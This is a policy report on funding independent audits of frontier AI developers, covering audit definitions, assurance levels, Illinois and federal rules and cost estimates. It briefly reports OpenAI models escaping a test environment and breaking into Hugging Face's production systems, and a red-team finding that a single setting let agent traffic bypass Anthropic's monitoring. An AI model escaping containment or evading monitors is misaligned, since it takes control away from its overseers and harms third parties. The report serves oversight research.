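# Who Should Pay for Independent Audits of Frontier AI Developers

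## What an independent audit is and the four decisions behind its funding

In an independent audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside body with access to non-public information examines the developer's safety and security claims and practices. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though in principle they could also be nonprofits or governments. Laws usually define frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, and add a revenue or spending test for the heavier duties.

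Who pays for such audits became a practical question in 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An Illinois act will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would impose a similar duty nationally. The risks are also no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

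### What counts as an audit

The most developed definition comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They have two activities in mind. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance a developer's figure for the computing power behind a training run. Evaluation, when it forms part of an audit, means measuring the developer's systems and practices against a standard: its own published safety policy, the law, or industry best practice. Both rest on deep, secure access to information the public can't see. The risks in scope are misuse by criminals or states, unintended behavior by the AI systems, theft and sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. (Several of the co-authors work at organizations that already test models for developers or could expect to carry out these audits, which is a reason to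 read their case for deep audits with some care.)

Plenty of work called auditing falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits of whole AI systems, requires a real audit to have an independent auditor and to follow a standard systematically. Most of the audits in the review lacked an outside auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

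The standard may be the harder condition to meet. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require only that a developer have some safety policy. An auditor can then carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows its own framework or the law, without judging whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois act calls for a compliance audit, which a developer can pass more easily if it promises little.

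Internal audit is different from independent audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a management function that reports to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. A company may outsource some or all of the work, but the people doing it still work for the board. Gomez and colleagues see internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny, and note that keeping the work in-house exposes fewer secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that such teams have some independence from the people building products, but not enough to give outsiders credible assurance. That seems right, because the readers who most need an audit are those who don't already trust the board.

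Most outside scrutiny so far has consisted of tests of a single model. The evaluator typically queries the model through an API (an interface that lets software use the model remotely) and never sees the developer's live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A developer keeps many models and versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for the flagship reveals little about the rest. The same model can also become riskier when someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A thief who copies the model's weights (its learned numbers) can run it without any of the safeguards around the public version.

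A case from March 2026 shows that testing a model through an API can miss flaws in the systems around it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, sent one employee to work inside Anthropic for three weeks and attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single software setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Querying the model from outside would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

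Security certificates fail for a different reason, which is that a developer can hold a clean one even if no outsider has assessed whether its models deceive users. Under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used schemes, an outside assessor checks an organization's information security, and AI developers display the results on their websites. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of auditing mature, but they find outside assessment of risks peculiar to AI, such as weak protection of model weights or adversarial attacks on the model itself, far less developed.

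### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits that meet the definition still vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a skeptical outsider can place in the auditor's conclusion. The level describes the audit, not the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What it demands | What the auditor can still miss |
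|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks on one system, with API access, some internal documents and a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, on one or more systems and on company practices, with partial access to model internals, internal records and staff across departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
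| AAL-3, high | A multiyear engagement with full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several separately selected teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks have never met |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors look for mistakes and sloppiness, and they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. From AAL-3 upward, they also try to catch deception, so they can't let the company decide which systems are relevant. The requirements for the auditor's independence also get stricter. AAL-1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, AAL-2 limits their dependence on any one client, and AAL-3 requires their funding to come from someone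 other than the audited company.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier system to get at least an AAL-1 audit, and they think the leading developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year with some investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says no other proposal in the literature asks for a wider audit. By contrast, AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a coordinating body called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to models, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff.

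Real engagements don't always fit the scale. METR's three weeks at Anthropic look like AAL-1 in length and staffing, but METR attacked a live internal monitoring system, which goes well past the API access that AAL-1 calls for. Each level combines time, access and method, but a developer can be generous with one and restrictive with another, so anyone comparing the prices of two audits needs to know how they differ on each.

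### The parties

Developers are the companies being audited, and at present they also grant or refuse access. The specialist evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. They include METR, Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by models, and SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist workforce, including government institutes, is only a few hundred full-time people, with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most of this work today.

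Accounting firms, law firms and security-testing companies could also take part. The large professional firms have the staff that the specialists lack, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the two groups work together, with one lead auditor taking responsibility for the whole audit and subcontracting the parts it can't do.

Regulators can set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish bad ones. Some governments test models themselves, notably through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, Hadfield and Clark proposed a more ambitious role for governments, which would license private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs would go further than a compliance audit by judging whether a developer's risk controls are adequate.

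The remaining parties matter mainly because they have money or rely on the result. Insurers need to know how risky a developer is before they cover it. Donors, mostly philanthropic foundations, already support the nonprofit evaluators. Business customers want to know whether a model is safe to build on, and a shared audit would save each of them from having to investigate separately. Taxpayers and the developers' shareholders rarely appear in proposals for AI audits but may end up paying part of the bill.

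### Four decisions inside "who pays"

Funding an audit involves four decisions: who hands over the money, who chooses the auditor, who sets the scope and the price, and who ultimately bears the cost. Each can fall to a different party, but people arguing about who should pay tend to treat them as one.

Suppose a regulator picks an auditor from an approved list, writes the questions, sets the fee at $2 million and bills the developer. The developer pays, then recovers half by charging business customers more and takes the other half out of profits. The developer has financed the audit without choosing the auditor or setting the terms, and its customers and shareholders have each borne $1 million of the cost. Now suppose a foundation pays a nonprofit evaluator to examine the same developer. The developer pays the evaluator nothing but decides which evaluator to let in and what it may look at.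 Replacing the developer's money removes only part of the problem because, as Brundage and colleagues describe, an evaluator that hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften its findings on this one.

Even careful work on independence can miss this separation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Its scale rises from self-review to a second team inside the same organization, then to an outside organization that the auditee pays, and finally to an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone other than the auditee both appoints and pays. The paper places most third-party audits of algorithms at the second-highest level. But an auditor whom a regulator picks and the developer pays, which is one of the main options for AI, has no obvious place on the scale.

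Their scheme also grades whether the auditee could have altered the evidence, and whether an auditor that is itself an AI system shares components, such as the underlying model, with the system it examines. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so even the best payment arrangement can't raise the grade of an audit that relies on logs the developer could have edited.

Scope deserves separate attention because it can determine what an audit finds before anyone starts work. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the terms: three researchers, six days, seven questions agreed in advance, no chance to query the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact any non-public information from the report.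 The original plan was for two days, and Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI agreed to further visits when the investigators needed to clear up questions. Still, the terms would have restricted the researchers just as much if a donor or a regulator had covered their costs.

Scope also affects price. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The audited models were mostly small classifiers built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to an audit of a whole company.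 It is still plausible that a developer that restricts access can make such an audit more expensive, and that for some questions no amount of money can make up for the missing access.

The party that finally bears a cost, which economists call the cost's incidence, may not be the one that was billed. The fee is also only part of the burden of an audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that hosting evaluators takes up a developer's engineering, security, legal and management time, which a donor's grant to the evaluator doesn't give back. They expect the relative burden to be heavier for the evaluators, who may have to pull staff away from research and from pre-release testing of other models.

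## What laws, bills and pledges say about payment

Lawmakers have written far more about which developers need an audit than about how to pay for one. Payment usually gets a sentence or two, and sometimes nothing. Illinois has gone furthest, with the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act repeats that law's payment clause almost word for word.

### Illinois

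JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone outside government who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts too, so a small laboratory inside a big conglomerate qualifies as large.

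From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that crosses the threshold later gets 90 days. The disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own safety framework and with other duties in the same part of the act, which requires transparency reports on new models and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must address ten topics, from the theft of model weights to the company's internal use of its own models, but the developer decides what to promise on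 each.

The developer also chooses the auditor, and no state agency approves auditors in advance or keeps a list of them. The act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and to conduct audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have such standards, but they barely exist yet for frontier AI, so the standards requirement will probably rule out few candidates. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the review to take place on its own premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

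The developer "may compensate a third party for its services", but it can't make any payment or its size depend on the results. That rules out contingent fees, such as a bonus for a clean report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

The act doesn't define a financial interest. An ordinary audit fee can't count as one, or the act's permission to pay auditors would make no sense, while shares in the developer clearly do. It is hard to predict how the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the act's main penalties, would treat a professional firm that resells the developer's models to its clients, or a nonprofit evaluator that has received a donation or free computing credits from the developer.

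The Illinois General Assembly did not cap the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer, bar the auditor from selling the developer other services, or require a change of auditor after a set number of years. Accounting has long experience with whether a ban on contingent fees is enough without such rules. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest but needn't state the fee, so readers will have to guess the size of the job from the list of personnel and the description of the methods.

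A developer that skips the audit could be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so concern for its reputation will probably motivate it more than the fine. The act does not penalize auditors, even for careless reports.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must also pay its pro rata share of what the agency expects to spend on administering the act that year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. This is in effect a small levy on the industry, but it doesn't pay for audits. The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If the agency spent $1.2 million and six companies had to file, equal shares would be $200,000 each, whereas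 shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold pay nothing, although the agency handles their incident reports too.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as substantially harmonized, but Illinois's audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). On outside assessment, California's SB 53 (2025) only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual third-party audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as first introduced in 2025, required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed the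 requirement before the act reached its final form.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would extend annual audits nationwide and add a more demanding review for the very largest companies. Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It shows no action since 23 July 2026, when Jay Obernolte of California introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 and the House referred it to two committees. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

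The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. It totals each over the preceding 36 months, including affiliates' amounts. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Security and evaluation count toward the spending total, so a developer's safety work, and apparently even its auditors' fees, can help it reach the spending thresholds.

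The spending test changes who needs an audit. A start-up that has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years and sold $100 million of services would need an audit under the federal bill if its model passes the computing threshold. It would not need one in Illinois, where its revenue is far too low. A company whose model also passes the threshold, with $600 million of yearly sales and $300 million of yearly AI spending, would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill, because its AI spending over three years comes to only $900 million. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the federal bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

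The bill would require every large developer to have an annual compliance audit, the first within a year of enactment. The developer would again choose the auditor. The payment clause matches the one in Illinois. The developer could pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

The federal audit would be stricter in some ways. The auditor could examine the developer's staff and systems as well as its documents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer couldn't make its audit easy by promising little in its framework. A developer that skipped the audit would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The audit would also be narrower in one way, because it would cover compliance with the framework but not with the rules on transparency reports.

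Very large developers would also need an ongoing assessment from an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. Under the bill, risk controls are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas a compliance auditor's report goes to the developer first.

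Section 5 of the bill, which creates this duty, sets no rule on fees. The developer presumably pays, since it must retain the IVO, but the bans on contingent payment and financial interests are in section 4 and apply only to compliance audits. The text of the bill therefore protects the section 5 review less, even though that review is more powerful. Regulations could close this gap. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and on disclosure of their funding and revenue, and could license an applicant only after finding that it had demonstrated independence from the AI industry.

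That finding may be hard to make, because an IVO's customers all belong to the industry. Probably only a handful of companies would meet the very-large test, and an IVO that depends on their fees is independent of the industry only in a looser sense, which the regulations would have to define. The regulations could limit how much income an IVO takes from one developer, or forbid consulting work. They probably couldn't let the government choose the IVO, because the bill makes developers responsible for retaining one.

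The bill would let the government order extra assessments, for example after a serious incident, but it doesn't settle who would pay for them. The Under Secretary could direct the order to either the developer or a licensed IVO. One stated purpose is to reproduce earlier findings, so the IVO could apparently be one that the developer didn't choose. An IVO with no contract with the developer would have nobody obvious to bill. An IVO with a flat-fee contract might have to absorb the cost, and would have a reason to keep the extra report short.

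IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless someone proved willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This should hold down their insurance costs and so their fees. It would also remove the threat of most such lawsuits, which might otherwise offset an IVO's wish to please its clients, and leave loss of the license as the main sanction. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

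The federal registration fee would cover fewer costs than the Illinois fee. Large developers would register every year and pay enough to cover the registry's cost, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. The fee wouldn't cover licensing and supervising IVOs, and the bill doesn't specify another source of money for that work. Taxpayers would pay for it unless officials can charge for licenses under some other power.

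Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence, and would recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after enactment but may have little to cover, because the bill allows 180 days for the licensing rules and another year between the first license and the first compulsory assessment.

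Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets. If the bill passed in this form before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place. The Illinois act provides for a milder outcome by letting a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated, provided that standard requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

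### The White House accord

The pledges with the nearest deadline, and the vaguest wording, are in the Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has no threshold of computing power or revenue and applies only to the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

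The September text had no dates, but Stan lists those that the companies and the administration's AI task force have since agreed. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance. A developer may therefore hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards for the audit, and could be negotiating the audit's scope and price while still deciding what the auditor will measure.

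Each company hires its own auditor and so presumably pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter entry requirements, but the December timetable doesn't settle these questions either. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and still keep its promise. It could perhaps also offer a bonus for a favorable report, a practice Illinois will forbid from 2028.

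The relationships formed through these first contracts under the accord, without independence rules, may carry over into the compulsory audits in Illinois. A firm that already knows a developer's systems will be quicker and cheaper than a newcomer when those audits begin, and the Illinois act does not stop the developer from keeping that firm on.

### State verification schemes and the EU code

Connecticut has an IVO pilot, and California considered a related scheme in SB 813, which failed. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would have chosen which approved body to approach.

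The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The outside evaluation needn't cover how the company is run.

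The code lets a provider skip the outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are already well understood, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so the search could easily fail. The provider selects the evaluators and would normally pay them, and the code sets no minimum fee. In principle, a provider could improve its chances of qualifying for the second exception by offering poor terms.

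Some outside evaluators also get free access to signatories' models after release, so they don't pay for queries but still bear the cost of their own time. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work, and the provider has no say in who is appointed.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Covers | Review and timing | Who chooses | Rule on payment | Fees to government |
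|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue in a year | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer may pay; no contingent fees or financial interests | Pro rata share of the cost of administering the act |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Annual, first within a year of enactment | Developer | Same as Illinois | Fee covering the cost of the registry |
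| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Developer, among licensed IVOs | None in section 5; regulations on conflicts and funding disclosure to follow | Same registry fee |
| White House accord (pledge) | Six signatories | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing | Developer | None | None |
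| EU Code of Practice (voluntary code) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Outside evaluation of models, with two exceptions | Developer | No minimum fee | None |

In every row the developer chooses the reviewer and is the natural party to pay. But Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to retain a compliance auditor and only permit it to pay one. A foundation or a common fund could cover the fee without obviously violating either text, and developers could agree to retain whichever auditor an outside body nominated. None of the five arrangements sets a price or requires anyone to publish one, and none stops a developer from passing the cost on to its customers.

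## What an audit costs

Frontier audits don't yet have a going rate. Compulsory audits haven't begun, and METR, which has carried out several of the best-known reviews, is funded by donations. The most direct estimate comes from Brundage and colleagues, who in January 2026 put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 at several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these numbers and don't break them down.

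NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects that the Illinois audit requirements are "undefined and potentially expensive". It is fair to call them undefined. Until auditors agree on what a frontier audit has to check, two honest firms could quote very different prices for meeting the same legal requirement.

### What makes up the cost

The full cost has six parts, and at most three of them appear on the auditor's invoice.

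| Part | On the invoice? | Does it grow with the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' labor | Yes | Partly: any audit needs time to learn the systems and write the report |
| Computing power and model access | Only what the auditor buys itself | With the number of models and tests, more than with revenue |
| Secure facilities and clearances | The auditor's share, through its rates | Little |
| The developer's staff time | No | Partly: someone has to gather documents and answer questions at any company |
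| Delay to a release | No | Yes, with the sales at stake |
| Fixing what the audit finds | No | Depends mostly on how good the safeguards already were |

Two developers that each train one frontier model could therefore need similar audits even if one has fifty times the other's revenue.

Some of what companies spend to comply with AI safety laws isn't an audit cost. In addition to audits, the Illinois act requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

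Overlapping laws can add to the fixed cost of an audit. *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, says that developers subject to several sets of rules end up reformatting the same evidence for each. It recommends a single file per model, built on the report that the EU code already calls for, and one yearly audit cycle for all jurisdictions. The memo was written about earlier Illinois and Michigan bills, but the recommendation still applies. Sharing a file and an audit cycle would probably save more on paperwork than on investigation, since the Illinois and EU reviews examine different things.

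### Auditors' labor

Labor is probably the largest item on most invoices, and its price can be roughly estimated from the budget of AVERI. Miles Brundage, lead author of the estimates above, founded this think tank, which promotes frontier auditing but doesn't conduct audits. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per staff-year, including any spending on offices and administration.

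As an illustration, take two audit teams at that rate:

- Ten people for six months make five staff-years, which cost about $2.3 million.
- Fifteen people for a full year cost about $7 million.

Both figures exclude computing costs. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the larger team would cost Anthropic about 0.01% of a year's revenue. A developer with revenue just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million would pay 1.4%.

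The rate could easily be too low. AVERI employs people to work on policy, whereas an auditor needs some people who can break into a monitoring system, and Kahn notes that the companies being audited often hire such people away with lucrative offers. A commercial firm would also add a profit margin and the cost of insurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could face liability far out of proportion to their fees, and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems as a result. Auditors who accept the work will presumably charge for the risk. But even at double the rate, the fifteen-person team would cost $14 million, which is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

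The staff-year figure also helps to make sense of the estimates by assurance level. At AVERI's rate, the AAL-1 range buys between 8 and 16 person-months, for example four people for two to four months. The $1 million floor for AAL-2 buys about 26 person-months, or a little over four people for half a year. That looks thin for an audit that is supposed to cover company practices, reproduce some of the developer's own tests and interview staff in several departments. The ten-person example may be nearer the mark. (Brundage is behind both AVERI's budget and the published estimates, so their rough agreement isn't much of a check.)

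Actual engagements have used far less labor:

- METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring took one person three weeks.
- In October 2026, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, again in three weeks.
- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the review of the Hugging Face break-in, took three people six days at OpenAI's offices.

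AVERI's rate comes to about $1,860 a day, assuming 250 working days a year. At that rate, the time spent on the three jobs would have cost roughly $28,000, $56,000 and $33,000, excluding any separate preparation and writing. These are small sums for what the researchers found, but each job covered only one system or one incident. If each of the ten topics in an Illinois safety framework needed two people for three weeks, the labor would cost about $560,000, near the top of the AAL-1 range.

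### Computing power and model access

Testing an AI agent means letting it work through long tasks, often many times, and paying for every token (a short chunk of text) it reads or writes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many agents through standard benchmarks, reports that the cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation. The team skipped running Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of web-browsing tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

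*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking AI models has risen even though the cost of running them has fallen. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, the average cost stayed roughly level, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass at several hundred dollars for the recent models it covers. The fullest collection of prices is Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026).

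| Evaluation | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one pass | Several hundred dollars, thousands for some models | *EarlyEval*; *The Price of Progress* |
| GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, one run | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, one run | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
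| The same, eight times each | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |

Most of the money goes on repeated runs, which an auditor can't really do without. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed consistently over eight runs.

Rare dangerous behavior is even harder to measure. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of its attempts at a task. An auditor would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 1 − 0.99ⁿ is at least 0.95. At the nine-benchmark project's average of about $1.84 per attempt, checking this one behavior in one situation would cost around $550. For a task as long as replicating a research paper, it would cost about $120,000, based on the $400 per attempt that Hugging Face gives for PaperBench.

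Some tests need expensive materials. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid for them. Ten would cost as much as an entire AAL-1 audit, perhaps more.

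Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks and benchmarks AI models, lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 for its computing budget on its *Funders* page, which gives a sense of what a serious independent testing program spends on computing. If an audit needed as much, computing would add about a quarter to the labor cost of the ten-person example. If Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-1 audit excludes computing, which they don't specify, the same amount would double the cost at the top of their published range and triple it at the bottom.

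Developers often cover this part of the cost in kind. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The developer gives up computing capacity it could have sold, but doesn't invoice anyone for it, so adding up audit fees understates the cost of audits.

A bigger budget doesn't help with every limit. According to Axios, testers often have to share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Goyal and colleagues suggest a way to work out when spending more can make up for missing access. For a given audit task, a researcher can plot every combination of access, queries and computing power that gives the same accuracy, and see how much more of one is needed when another is limited. When they trained small networks to detect lies by four language models, access to one layer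 of the model's internal activity was crucial, while extra queries and computing helped modestly. On kinds of lies the detector had not trained on, more computing still helped, but deeper access did not always help.

A contract could use such a curve to calculate how much a developer that refuses access to internals would pay for the extra queries needed instead. This only works for tasks where queries can substitute for that access, and someone would first have to measure the curve for each kind of audit.

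### Secure facilities and clearances

Auditors who see model weights or unreleased systems need a secure place to work. Brundage and colleagues list the usual options, such as monitored laptops, rooms on the developer's premises, and isolated computing environments that let auditors run tests without the developer watching. Auditors at the highest level may also need government security clearances.

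Auditors are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with two clients needs nearly the same defenses as one with ten, so the cost per audit should fall as the market grows. For now, there are only a handful of clients, so each has to pay a large share of the cost of those defenses.

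The cost of the more ambitious protections is hard to guess. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which special hardware keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer, but only on small models that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues think such methods need large efficiency gains before they can work on frontier models.

### Costs that never reach an invoice

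Hosting auditors also takes up the developer's staff time. If every two auditors kept one employee busy full-time, the ten-person audit would take two and a half staff-years from the developer. That is about $1.2 million at AVERI's rate, and engineers at frontier companies probably cost a good deal more.

An audit's cost and disruption depend on what it covers. Gomez and colleagues rank three kinds of internal audit, and their ranking should roughly hold for outside auditors too. Tests of the models themselves cost the most and interfere most with releases, because they require scarce specialists and dedicated infrastructure. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, rank second, since ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, are the cheapest. The ranking is a judgment and includes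 no dollar amounts. Many developers already have outsiders test their models, so part of the expensive setup exists, which reduces the added cost of auditing them.

A delayed release could cost more than everything else combined. Suppose an audit delayed a new model by a week, and the model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 1%. At third-quarter rates, the company would lose or postpone about $13 million, nearly twice the yearly cost of the fifteen-person team. Some of that money would arrive later, but a rival could use the week to win customers.

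How much an audit delays a release depends heavily on the type of audit. No release has to wait for the annual compliance audit in Illinois. Testing before a release can cause a delay, and developers seem to limit it by giving testers less time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days to study a model, when they used to get weeks.

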